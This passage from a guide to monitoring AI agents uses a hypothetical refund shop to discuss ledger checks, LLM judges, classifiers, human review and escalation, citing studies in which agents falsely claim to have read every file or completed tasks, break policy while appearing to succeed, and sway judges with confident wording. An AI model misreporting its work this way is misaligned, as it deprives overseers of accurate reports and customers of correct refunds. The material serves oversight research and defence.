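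An early version of the monitor asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of right ones. The model didn't have the right answer, so it had no way to verify the one it was judging. Searching for a number in a log is easier, and code does it the same way every time.

### Claims to have read everything

None of the four agents in RetryRealistic ran on one of today's strongest models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, without breaking any tools. In its test, OverclaimBench, an agent reviews a collection of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, that fits entirely in the model's context window. Twelve models completed 1,140 runs.

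The researchers measured from the transcript how much each agent had read:

1. For each file, a program finds the lines that occur in no other file.
2. It searches the tool outputs for those lines, including the outputs that any helper agents received.
3. If at least one such line appears, the file counts as touched. A file name or an attempt to open the file is not enough.

This standard is generous, since 17.8% of the runs that touched every file had read less than half of the distinctive lines. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. An LLM judge, given the agent's report and the list of untouched files, found that the agent claimed the review was complete in 52.8% of incomplete reviews and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. Smyth and colleagues call both groups misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of incomplete reviews, and the share ranges from 59%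 for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The files also contained planted defects. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, against 32.4% for runs that touched every file. The misses came largely from not reading the relevant lines, rather than from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read those lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that someone should look again.

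The percentages don't carry over to refunds. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly against Claude Opus. Requiring agents to delegate work to helpers increased coverage, but 83–100% of the reviews that were still incomplete remained misleading, depending on the model.

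If a shop's refund agent writes that it has checked the refund rules, the shop can search the tool outputs for a line that only the current rules contain. If the agent skips a step without mentioning it, there is no false statement to test, so the shop has to start from its list of required steps and look for each one in the log.

### A correct query for a misread question

None of these checks tests whether the agent understood the request. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, describes a system that let health insurance analysts query data in ordinary language. A clinical reviewer asked for hospital readmission rates among patients with congestive heart failure who belonged to Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public health insurance, since January 2024. The agent wrote a valid database query, which ran and returned a plausible number.

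A reviewer found three mistakes in the agent's answer. The agent had included members of the traditional Medicare scheme, used an outdated list of diagnosis codes, and started the period a year too early. A tool-output check would have passed the answer because the number came from the database. The project's end-to-end evaluation also missed the mistakes, since it tested only whether the query ran and the output looked plausible. Google's advice on end-to-end tests depends on the tester knowing the right answer, which nobody had worked out here.

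Thoughtworks recommends testing each stage between the question and the result. For each one, the team writes down what must be true, how to measure it, how much deviation is acceptable, who is responsible for the problem and what happens when the test fails. In this case, one test would require "since January 2024" to produce the right start date, and another would compare the diagnosis codes with the approved list. The consultancy sells this kind of work and gives no figures on how many errors the tests prevent, but the case is a good argument for testing the interpretation of the question separately from the query.

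The refund agent could record its interpretation before acting: "item: kettle; complaint: arrived broken; customer wants: money back". A separate program can then check that the payment matches this note. If the agent misread the message and wrote "toaster", the payment will still match the note, but both will be wrong. Asking the customer to confirm the item and the amount before the agent issues the refund would catch most of these cases, but it adds a message to the exchange.

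### A correct result from a broken procedure

A ledger check can also pass a run that broke the rules on the way. Cao and colleagues look for these *corrupt successes* by comparing what the agent told the user with the data it received and with the written policy, its actions with the policy, and its claims about actions with the actions in the log. The last comparison has two error codes, one for an action the agent claimed but didn't perform and one for an action it performed but didn't mention. The shop needs both, because a customer who is told the claim was refused may still receive $686.

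Counting only clean runs changed which model looked better. On the benchmark's retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded in 68% of runs and Kimi-K2-Thinking in 61%. After Cao and colleagues removed the corrupt successes, the rates fell to 16% and 27%. A shop that compared only final database states would have chosen Mistral-Large-3, which broke the rules more often. *Willful Disobedience* similarly found at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score, although many of its violations concerned only formatting.

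Cao and colleagues used an LLM judge to make their comparisons. They then read all 131 airline runs the judge had flagged as corrupt and agreed with it in 94–95% of them. This shows that the judge raised few false alarms, but not how many corrupt runs it missed. The judge also had the benchmark's notes on what each task required, which no team has for a live request.

One airline run shows that a comparison with the final database can also be too strict. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel her ticket, which the rules did not allow. The agent refused, then offered a new booking for $186, which the rules did allow, and she accepted. The simulation ended before the agent could book, and the run got full marks because the database was unchanged. If the agent had made the booking, the benchmark would have failed the run. The shop's ledger check could be too strict in the same way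 if it required a refund for every approved claim and a customer had chosen a replacement.

Code can find many broken procedures without a judge. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk and planted six types of fault in correct runs. A refund paid without the required eligibility check produced exactly the same reply to the customer as a proper one. Eight rules applied to the action log caught every fault of four types, including the skipped check, and flagged none of 100 clean runs. They missed every fault of the other two types, in which the agent either fetched the order a second time instead of the policy or added an invented promise to its reply.

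Mohammadi then added a rule that required the agent to use the tools in a fixed order. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent had failed to fetch the policy and still flagged no clean runs. But when a real agent did the work, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other eight rules had passed. Agents can reach the same result in different ways, so the shop should require a photo before payment without fixing the order of every other step. It should also test its rules on more than 100 good runs. Even with no false alarms in 100 runs, the true rate could still be 3.6%, or about 356 false alarms a day for the shop.

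### Blocking an action or checking it afterwards

Checking before the payment can prevent a loss that a later check could only find. But an early check delays valid refunds when it is wrong, and it can't confirm a payment that hasn't been made yet.

Simple blocking rules reliably prevent the errors they cover. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested a gate that stopped any change to a database until the agent had logged a successful verification. With the gate, none of 467 changes went through unverified, compared with 4.3% before. The agent completed 49% of tasks with the gate and 46% without it, a difference that chance could explain. About half the tasks still failed for other reasons.

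*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) used a broader set of rules. Its software keeps a list of the records the agent has fetched and checks each proposed change against that list with code, so the check needs no extra model call. In retail, for example, the order must belong to the customer, and a refund must go to a payment method that appears in the records. The software allows the action, returns it to the agent with the rule it broke, or blocks it.

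One model, Kimi-K2.5, raised its success rate on retail tasks from 57.5% to 70.6%. The agent could also see the list of records, so the rules don't account for all of this gain. On telecom tasks, the model's success rate fell from 90.8% to 76.5%, and two other models also did worse on single attempts. Customers in those tasks can change the data themselves, so the stored records may have been out of date. For the same reason, a refund rule should check the current order rather than a copy from earlier in the conversation.

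In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested automatic checks on commands that agents type into a computer. Together, the checks caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also rejected 10.0% of valid ones. All the false rejections came from one uncertain check, which compared a command's options with incomplete help pages. The checks with a definite answer, such as whether the program exists, caught half of the errors and never rejected a valid command. Althoubi therefore lets the definite checks block commands and the uncertain one only warn. If the shop used a check that wrongly blocked 10% of valid refunds, it would hold up 990 of them a day.

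Whether a check can catch a mistake also depends on how the agent specifies the action. When agents replaced text by line number and the file had shifted by one line, the edit silently damaged 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace failed with an error instead. Similarly, a payment call should give the item's product code and price rather than "item 2 on the order", so that the adapter can reject the call if the code and price don't match. Like Althoubi's checks, this one wouldn't judge whether the agent intended the right change.

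The shop could combine early and late checks like this:

| When | What the software checks | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | The amount is no higher than the price paid for the item, the order belongs to this customer, the item has no earlier refund, and the file contains a photo | Hold the payment for a member of staff |
| Before the message | The ledger contains one matching payment | Send "We are arranging your refund" instead |
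| Every hour | Every refund in the ledger has a matching claim and message, and every message about a refund has a payment | Record a defect, and open an incident if the total exceeds the tolerance |

The check must take the price in the first row from the original sale in the ledger, not from the order tool that the agent used. It would then stop the $480 refund for the $48 kettle.

Holding the message does less harm than holding the payment, because a customer loses little by waiting a minute for confirmation. The adapter could also write the sentence about money, using the amount in the ledger, so the agent can't state a different one.

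The hourly comparison catches payments that appear late or twice, as well as mistakes in the early checks. The shop could run it nightly instead, but at 100 bad refunds a day, about 100 would go out between runs rather than about four. Neither schedule will catch a refund for a toaster when the customer complained about a kettle, because someone has to read the customer's message to find that mistake.

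## Choosing which runs people review

To find misread requests, such as the toaster refund, someone has to read what customers wrote. If that takes three minutes per run, reading all 10,000 would take 500 hours a day, the work of more than 60 full-time staff. The shop can read perhaps 200 a day, so it has to choose carefully which ones to read.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge could read every run and pass the suspicious ones to people. Advani tested how well such judges detect false success on 9,876 published runs from tau2-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so it identifies failed runs regardless of what the agent claimed.

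Advani sorted the failures by checking the agent's last message against two lists of phrases. A run counted as a false success if the message said something like "Your refund has been processed", and as an honest failure if it contained "I'm unable to" or a transfer to a human. Messages that matched both lists, or neither, counted as unclear.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
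|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The last three columns are shares of the failures. False successes made up about 6% of all runs. Their share of failures also varied widely by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customers there could check the result themselves, but Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, since it rests on one domain with 15 false successes.

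Another 1,879 runs came from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps, where agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. All of these runs had failed, but the agents had recorded 76% of them as successes.

The study scores judges by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

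Five judges read about 300 of the tau2-bench runs under five sets of instructions, such as following a checklist or reviewing the run turn by turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 0.64. Giving Sonnet the benchmark's description of the correct actions raised its score only from 0.58 to 0.63. On AppWorld, where the judges had to tell false successes from admitted failures, the best score was 0.54.

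### Why confident wording gets through

According to Advani, judges take a confident closing message as evidence that the agent did the work. When the judges compared a failed run that claimed success with one that admitted failure, they were more suspicious of the one that admitted failure 70–82% of the time. This is partly reasonable, because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. But a team that reviewed the runs such a judge flagged would mostly read ones in which the agent had already admitted the problem.

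In a small experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of honest failures as confident claims of success, leaving the actions unchanged. Two judges each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 runs, so wording alone can sway a judge, though it usually didn't.

A judge that trusts confident messages will be correct about most of the tau2-bench runs, because more than 80% of them succeeded, but it will miss the failures the shop is looking for. The wording of the closing message can't fully explain the judges' errors, since Sonnet reached only 0.64 even after Advani removed that message. The AppWorld runs had no closing message, and there the judges seemed to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success.

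### A classifier that counts words

Advani got better results with much simpler software. The classifiers count the words and pairs of words in a run, such as "has been" or "refund of", and learn from labelled examples how much weight to give each one. On tau2-bench tasks absent from the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. They took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge. On AppWorld, a classifier that counted tool calls instead of words reached 0.95. Agents that falsely claimed success there had often read data repeatedly without changing any.

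The shop needs to separate false successes from real ones, which is what the 0.83 measures. The 0.95 is less useful because that classifier separated false successes from failures the agents had admitted, which the shop already knows about.

The score of 0.83 may be too high, because the labels depend partly on wording. By definition, every false success contained a phrase like "has been processed", while the real successes could contain any wording, so a classifier can raise its score by recognising those phrases. Advani found that hiding the 30 most important phrases barely changed the score, and that a classifier did almost as well using the rest of the run as it did using the closing message. But both checks gave scores above 0.92, so they seem to come from an easier test in which the same tasks appeared in the training data, and the classifier may have recognised the tasks instead.

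If staff read the 10% of runs that look most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes with the classifier, and half of its flags would be correct. With the best judge, they would find 13%. The study also reports that 58% of the judge's flags were correct, but this isn't comparable with the classifier's figure. The reported numbers imply that almost half of the judge's test runs were false successes, compared with about 7% of the classifier's. At 7%, only about one in nine of the judge's flags would be correct.

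The judges in this study are also old by now, and the newest dates from 2025. The classifiers need training data from the domain where they will be used. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind raised one design to between 0.79 and 0.83 but made another worse. Classifiers trained on runs by 2024 models scored 0.73 on runs by newer ones, so the shop would have to retrain its classifier after changing the agent's model.

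At a 1% failure rate, staff would have to read 5,000 to 10,000 random runs to collect 50 to 100 examples of bad ones. A ledger check can label false successes without anyone reading the runs, but a classifier trained on those labels would mostly find what the check already finds. The shop would gain more from a classifier for misread requests, and only people can label those.

### Judges with more evidence

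Later work suggests that judges do better when they see the agent's actions or can check the result themselves. In Mohammadi's simulated refund desk, a fairly small model that saw only the request and the final reply could not detect four kinds of planted fault, because the faults left the reply unchanged. It flagged between 34% and 76% of runs containing one of these faults, but it flagged the original, correct runs just as often. Mohammadi recommends always subtracting the flag rate on the correct originals from the rate on the faulty runs. When the same model had to check each step, it caught every fault of these four kinds and flagged none of 100 correct runs.

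Turn-by-turn instructions brought no such improvement in Advani's study. One possible reason is that Mohammadi planted a single clear fault in each correct run, while the failures in tau2-bench occurred naturally and were messier.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave judges tools to inspect the databases, files, documents and web pages that agents had worked with, and tested the judges on 516 runs. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of real positives it finds, and has a maximum of 100. Tools raised GPT-5-mini's score from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 without tools, so a stronger judge can partly make up for a lack of access.

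The gains were smallest on database tasks, which are the closest to refunds. Tools raised GPT-5-mini's score by 2 points to 67 and DeepSeek-V3.2's by 6 points to 73. Shi and colleagues kept roughly equal numbers of successes and failures for these tasks, so a judge that always answered "success" would score about 67.

A model can also write a check in code instead of giving a verdict itself. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) generates a program for each task that compares the database before and after the run. If the agent writes that it cancelled a booking but the database shows no cancellation, the program goes by the database. On 58 tau2-bench tasks, the programs agreed with the official verdicts with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

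Zhang and colleagues designed the method on those same tasks, though, and supplied a statement of what each task tested, which a team wouldn't have for a live request. On two benchmarks not used in the design, kappa was 0.47 and 0.55. Most of the programs' mistakes were rejections of correct work, so a team using them would have many false alarms to review.

*StateAct* (2026) describes a checker for agents that operate a computer. The checker gets the original task and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages or its reasons for thinking it has finished, so the agent's confident wording can't influence it. A version for refunds could read the customer's message, work out what the shop owes, and only then look in the ledger. This is the most promising design for the toaster mistake because it interprets the request a second time. The second interpretation can also be wrong, especially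 if the same model makes both.

Judges are likely to keep making some mistakes even with better access. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges accepted runs in which the agent did only part of the task or ignored a condition such as "cheapest". They also rejected correct runs when the change didn't show on the screen. A judge of refund runs might similarly accept a run that refunded only one of two broken items.

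### Whether the agent can tell that it failed

The shop could also ask the agent how confident it is in each refund and review the ones it is least sure about. This works only if the agent is less confident about its bad runs, a property called *discrimination*. Many studies report *calibration* instead, which means that when an agent gives a 90% chance of success, it succeeds about 90% of the time. An agent that gets 99% of refunds right and always reports 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for choosing runs to review.

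*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties on 100 difficult coding tasks. After one agent finished a task, a fresh agent built on the same model inspected the result and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
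| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The estimates of success were far too high and barely differed between good and bad work. Estimates made before the work began separated the two slightly better, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64, but with only 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a plausible solution raises the assessor's estimate. In one task, the assessor initially estimated 45% because it doubted that the agent could find the right setting, then raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a neat but wrong solution.

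Telling the assessor to look for bugs lowered the estimates. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell equally for good and bad work, which improves calibration but doesn't help anyone choose what to review. With the other two models, they fell more for failures than for successes, though again the sample was too small to be sure.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that calibration was clearly better in newer models. Discrimination improved on customer-service tasks but not on general research tasks, where some of the most recent models did worse. The customer-service result is encouraging for a refund agent, but it comes from only 26 tasks, which each agent repeated five times. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violations in those tasks.

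*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in experiments with four models, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step the agent had reached. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that calculating confidence from features of the whole run works better than using a single stated number.

Training can also help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent's confidence on whether its attempts eventually succeeded. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. The shop could use such an agent to find the kinds of request that staff should handle instead, but the agent would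 be less useful for finding one bad refund among 100 nearly identical kettle claims.

Recording a confidence figure for each run takes little work. Before relying on these figures, the shop should compare those for refunds that reviewers found good with those for refunds they found bad. It shouldn't exempt a run from review just because its confidence figure is high.

### Most flags will be false alarms

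Suppose the shop finds a check with a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. This is a little better than Advani's classifier, whose published results at the 10% setting work out at 72% and about 5%. On a day with 10,000 runs, of which 100 are bad:

- The check flags 80% of the 100 bad runs, which is 80.
- It also flags 5% of the 9,900 good runs, which is 495.
- Staff receive 575 flags, and 80 of them, or about 14%, are real.

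At three minutes each, the 575 flags would take almost 29 hours to read. Good runs are 99 times as common as bad ones, so even a check with a small error rate on good runs flags more good runs than bad ones.

| False alarm rate | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 10 | 89% |

Perfect recall would help much less. If the check caught all 100 bad runs but kept its 5% false alarm rate, only 17% of the runs it flagged would be bad. So when comparing two checks, the shop should look first at how often each flags good runs. Published precision figures won't apply to the shop, because benchmarks usually have a far higher failure rate than its 1%.

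A second, slower check could examine only the flagged runs. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with the software that screens its models' outputs for policy violations. Running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on suspicious cases cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1%.

If the shop's second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 64 real flags and about 25 false ones, so 72% of the remaining flags would be real. The two checks together would miss 36 of the 100 bad runs, compared with 20 for the first check alone. If confident wording misleads both checks, their mistakes would not be independent, and the share of real flags would rise less.

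### A random sample beside the flags

Someone who reads only flagged runs learns nothing about the failures the check misses. If the check never flags a toaster refund for a broken kettle, staff could read flagged runs for a year without finding one. They also couldn't tell whether the total failure rate was 1% or 3%. The shop therefore needs to read some runs picked at random from all 10,000, flagged or not.

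If a share *p* of runs is bad, the probability that *n* random runs are all good is (1 − p)^n. The probability of finding at least one bad run is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 300, this comes to 95%, as it did for the 300 dummy orders. Reaching 95% for a failure that affects 0.1% of runs takes about 3,000 reviews.

If reviewers read *n* random runs and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. It works because the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when the failure rate p is small, and e^(−3) is about 5%. After 300 clean reviews, the shop can say that the rate is probably below 1%. But it could still be 0.5%, which would mean 50 wrong refunds every day.

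Finding a failure takes fewer reviews than measuring how common failures are. If staff find 3 bad runs among 300, the best estimate of the failure rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%. A team that tolerates a rate of up to 0.5% couldn't tell whether it had exceeded that limit. Estimating a 1% rate to within 0.3 percentage points takes about 4,200 reviews, which can be spread over several weeks as long as the agent doesn't change during that time.

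The pace of reviewing also affects silence time. At 300 random reviews a day, the shop would have a 95% chance of noticing a new failure that affects 1% of runs on the first day. At 50 a day, it would take six days to reach the same chance, and the agent would have issued about 600 bad refunds by then. Srikumar and Nguyen mention that network engineers often log only one data packet in 1,000. At that rate, the shop's reviewers would read ten runs a day and need a month to reach 300.

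Sampling randomly from all requests is inefficient when failures cluster in one type of request. Suppose that 5% of requests involve more than one item, and the agent gets 20% of these wrong but makes no other mistakes. The overall failure rate is 1%, so reviewers would need to check about 300 requests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If they sampled only the multi-item requests, they would need to check 14.

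The shop should therefore sample some groups more heavily, such as large refunds, unusual payment methods and requests covered by a rule that has just changed. When it calculates the overall failure rate, it has to weight each group by its true share of requests, or the extra reviews will make the agent look worse than it is.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers also miss bad runs and reject good ones. Suppose they mark 3% of a random sample as bad. Earlier tests with runs whose true status the shop knew have shown that they catch 80% of bad runs (their *sensitivity*) and correctly pass 98% of good ones (their *specificity*). If the true rate is *p*, the observed rate is:

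observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78 ≈ 1.3%

In a sample of 1,000 runs, about 13 would be bad. Reviewers would catch 10 of these and wrongly reject 20 of the 987 good ones, so two-thirds of the 30 failures they report would be mistakes.

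The result depends heavily on specificity. The same 3% would imply a true rate of 2.5% if specificity were 99%, and no mistakes if it were 97%. The shop would need thousands of known good runs to tell 97% from 98% reliably, so it takes less work to have a second person read every run the first one rejects. This removes most false rejections but doesn't catch the bad runs that the first reviewer passed.

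A specificity of 98% may also be optimistic. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), two people judged whether a web-browsing agent had succeeded in each of 103 runs, and they agreed on only about 80% of the runs. Refund rules are probably clearer than many web tasks, but the shop should measure agreement between its own reviewers before trusting a rate of 1% or 2%.

### How well people review an agent's work

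The best recent evidence on reviewers comes from an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-six people, most with intermediate programming skills, each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in another third, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the rest. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

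Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. Most had tried to check the code, but their checks often couldn't have found the problem:

| How far the review got | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Tested a risk related to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
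| Fixed the defect this way | 26 |

They fixed the other two in different ways. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this, and neither did asking the agent to check its work. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen at once that the total wasn't zero.

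Confidence was a poor guide for people too. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect and rated their confidence, they gave it a 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. This doesn't prove that slower reviewing would find more defects, because fixing one also takes time, but a strict quota of 20 runs an hour still seems unwise.

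Seeing a failure made participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since only six people contributed to the second figure. If the effect is that brief, it would help little at the refund shop, where a reviewer of random runs will usually see dozens of good ones between failures.

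After participants saw their results from the first round, the share they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the gain. Programming skill also helped, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

These were short tasks with planted defects and little at stake, and refund clerks may do better on claims they understand. But if the shop's reviewers also caught only 39% of bad runs, the observed 3% would imply a true rate of 2.7% instead of 1.3%.

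Older research calls the same tendency *automation bias*, or relying too much on a system's output and discounting evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did realistic versions of their own work. This favours reviewers who know refunds over hired raters with no stake in the answer.

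When people must approve an agent's actions one by one, those who see the same request many times begin to approve it without reading it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) and others call this *approval fatigue*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity regard it as a central weakness of human oversight. The paper also summarises Anthropic's data on how people use its agents, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble, though the summary doesn't show whether they interrupted the right runs.

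More flags can therefore lead to worse reviewing. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. Using a model of reviewers rather than a study of real ones, it argues that the second system can be less safe because the reviewer tires and starts approving everything. Experience in computer security supports this. Srikumar and Nguyen write that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many false, and that 71% report burnout. The refund shop's 575 flags, with six false alarms for every real one, could tire its reviewers in the same way.

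People are more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own, so the review page could first show only the customer's message, the photo and the order. The reviewer enters which item the shop should refund and the amount, and only then sees what the agent did. This takes longer than clicking "approve", but it makes the toaster mistake hard to miss. The page should also hide the agent's summary and the results of automatic checks until the reviewer has answered.

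### Complaints and reading as a customer would

Customers review every refund they receive, but they are more likely to report a missing refund than an overpayment. A drop in complaints could even mean that the agent is refunding too much.

Complaints can also be hard to distinguish from the usual level of dissatisfaction, as Anthropic found when its routing error made some answers worse. If the shop links each complaint to its run record and ledger entry, a clerk can see within minutes whether the customer is right, and the shop can compare complaint rates by product, payment method and agent version. A complaint that the ledger confirms is more useful than a typical classifier flag, because someone outside the system has already found a discrepancy.

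Reading the output as a customer would is useful for finding common failures. Wu estimated that a person reading the output found about 70% of the personal assistant's failures, and set aside half an hour a week for it. In that time, one of the shop's employees could read ten complete exchanges without looking at the logs. Ten runs have only a 10% chance of including a failure that affects 1% of refunds, but a 95% chance of revealing one that affects at least 26%, such as an empty message, the wrong currency or instructions that make no sense. The best time for this reading is just after the shop changes the model, the instructions or a tool.

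With ten hours of reviewing a day, the shop could divide its 200 reviews like this:

| Runs a day | How the shop chooses them | What they can find |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | The runs that a classifier or judge scores as most suspicious | Individual bad refunds of kinds the check can recognise |
| 50 | At random from all runs | A failure of any kind that affects 1% of runs, with 95% probability within six days |
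| 30 | At random from one risky group, such as multi-item orders | A failure that affects 10% of that group, with 96% probability on the same day |
| 20 | Complaints about refunds | Missing and late payments, and faults that affect particular customers |

These probabilities assume that the reviewer recognises every bad run. If reviewers catch 80% of them, finding a failure that affects 1% of runs takes about 375 random reviews, or between seven and eight days, instead of 300 reviews.

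The split should change with the results. If reviewers keep finding failures in the random runs that the classifier scored as harmless, the shop should move reviews from the flagged runs to the random ones until it knows what the classifier is missing.

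## Escalating inside the organisation and reporting outside it

When a ledger check or a reviewer finds a bad refund, someone has to decide who else to tell and how soon. Most companies already have escalation rules, but these usually start with a count of errors.

### Why the error rate never reaches its limit

A typical rule pages an engineer when more than 1% of tool calls fail. The refund agent makes about 30,000 calls a day and 30 of them fail, so its error rate is 0.1%. If the agent got every refund wrong, the rate would still be 0.1%, because the payment calls succeed.

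Lowering the limit wouldn't help. At 0.05%, the rule would page someone every day about calls that worked on the second try, but it would still never page anyone about the refunds. The shop needs triggers that use different information.

### Triggers based on what the agent did

Iyer proposes that a team running agents should escalate after any of four events: an unexpected chain of actions, a tool whose effect differs from its description, an agent that gains authority partway through a run, or an irreversible action outside the scope the team declared. Any of these can happen while every call returns status 200.

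To detect these failures, software has to compare the agent's actions with a statement of what the agent may do, which someone has to write first. For the refund agent, it might read: "Pay refunds up to the price paid, to the original card, once per item, and write only to the customer who made the claim." The software also has to check sequences of actions. Updating the card on a customer's account and paying a refund may each be fine, but an agent that pays a refund straight after updating the card could be sending money to a thief.

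Iyer's list covers broken rules and out-of-scope actions. The shop's ledger comparison supplies a third kind of trigger, and financial regulation supplies two more.

| Trigger | Example at the shop | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| A broken rule about permitted actions | The agent pays without a photo of the damage | The action log with the required steps |
| An irreversible action outside the declared scope | The agent deletes a customer's account after a complaint | Each action with the written scope |
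| A mismatch with the system of record | The agent pays $480 for a $48 kettle | The payment with the original sale |
| A cluster of small failures with one cause | Six buyers of the same lamp each get $3 too little | Defects grouped by product, tool or agent version |
| A breached tolerance | More than 50 wrong refunds in a day | The daily count with a limit fixed in advance |

Some failures become visible only where another system uses the agent's output. Suppose the shop's purchasing software bills the kettle's supplier whenever the agent records "arrived broken". If the agent misreads complaints, the supplier gets wrong invoices. The refunds team sees ordinary refunds and the purchasing team sees ordinary codes, so each has reason to think the other is responsible for the problem. Iyer recommends that teams jointly name an owner for the boundary between such systems, with an alert when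 the pattern of outputs changes.

Iyer's public example of a boundary failure is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that treated an averaged estimate of people's income as their actual income and raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts. As Iyer points out, Robodebt used simple arithmetic and no language model, but the receiving system also treated an estimate as fact.

Triggers may achieve little without clear owners. Iyer scored how well a modelled team could detect, contain and escalate 15 failures. Five scored in the lowest band, and four of those had no clear owner. Naming owners for tool descriptions, chains of actions and boundaries lifted all five out of that band without adding any triggers. The model assumes that such teams lack these owners, so the result can't show how common the gap is. It is still a good reason for the shop to name an owner for each trigger before adding more.

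### Ten incidents as a test of escalation rules

An escalation rule can look sensible and still miss the cases it was written for. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compiles eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response, drawn from AI law and fields such as public health and finance, and applies them to ten incidents. Most of the criteria also have an equivalent inside a company.

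| Criterion | What it asks | Equivalent at the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI contribute, and how sure is anyone? | Did the agent handle this refund? |
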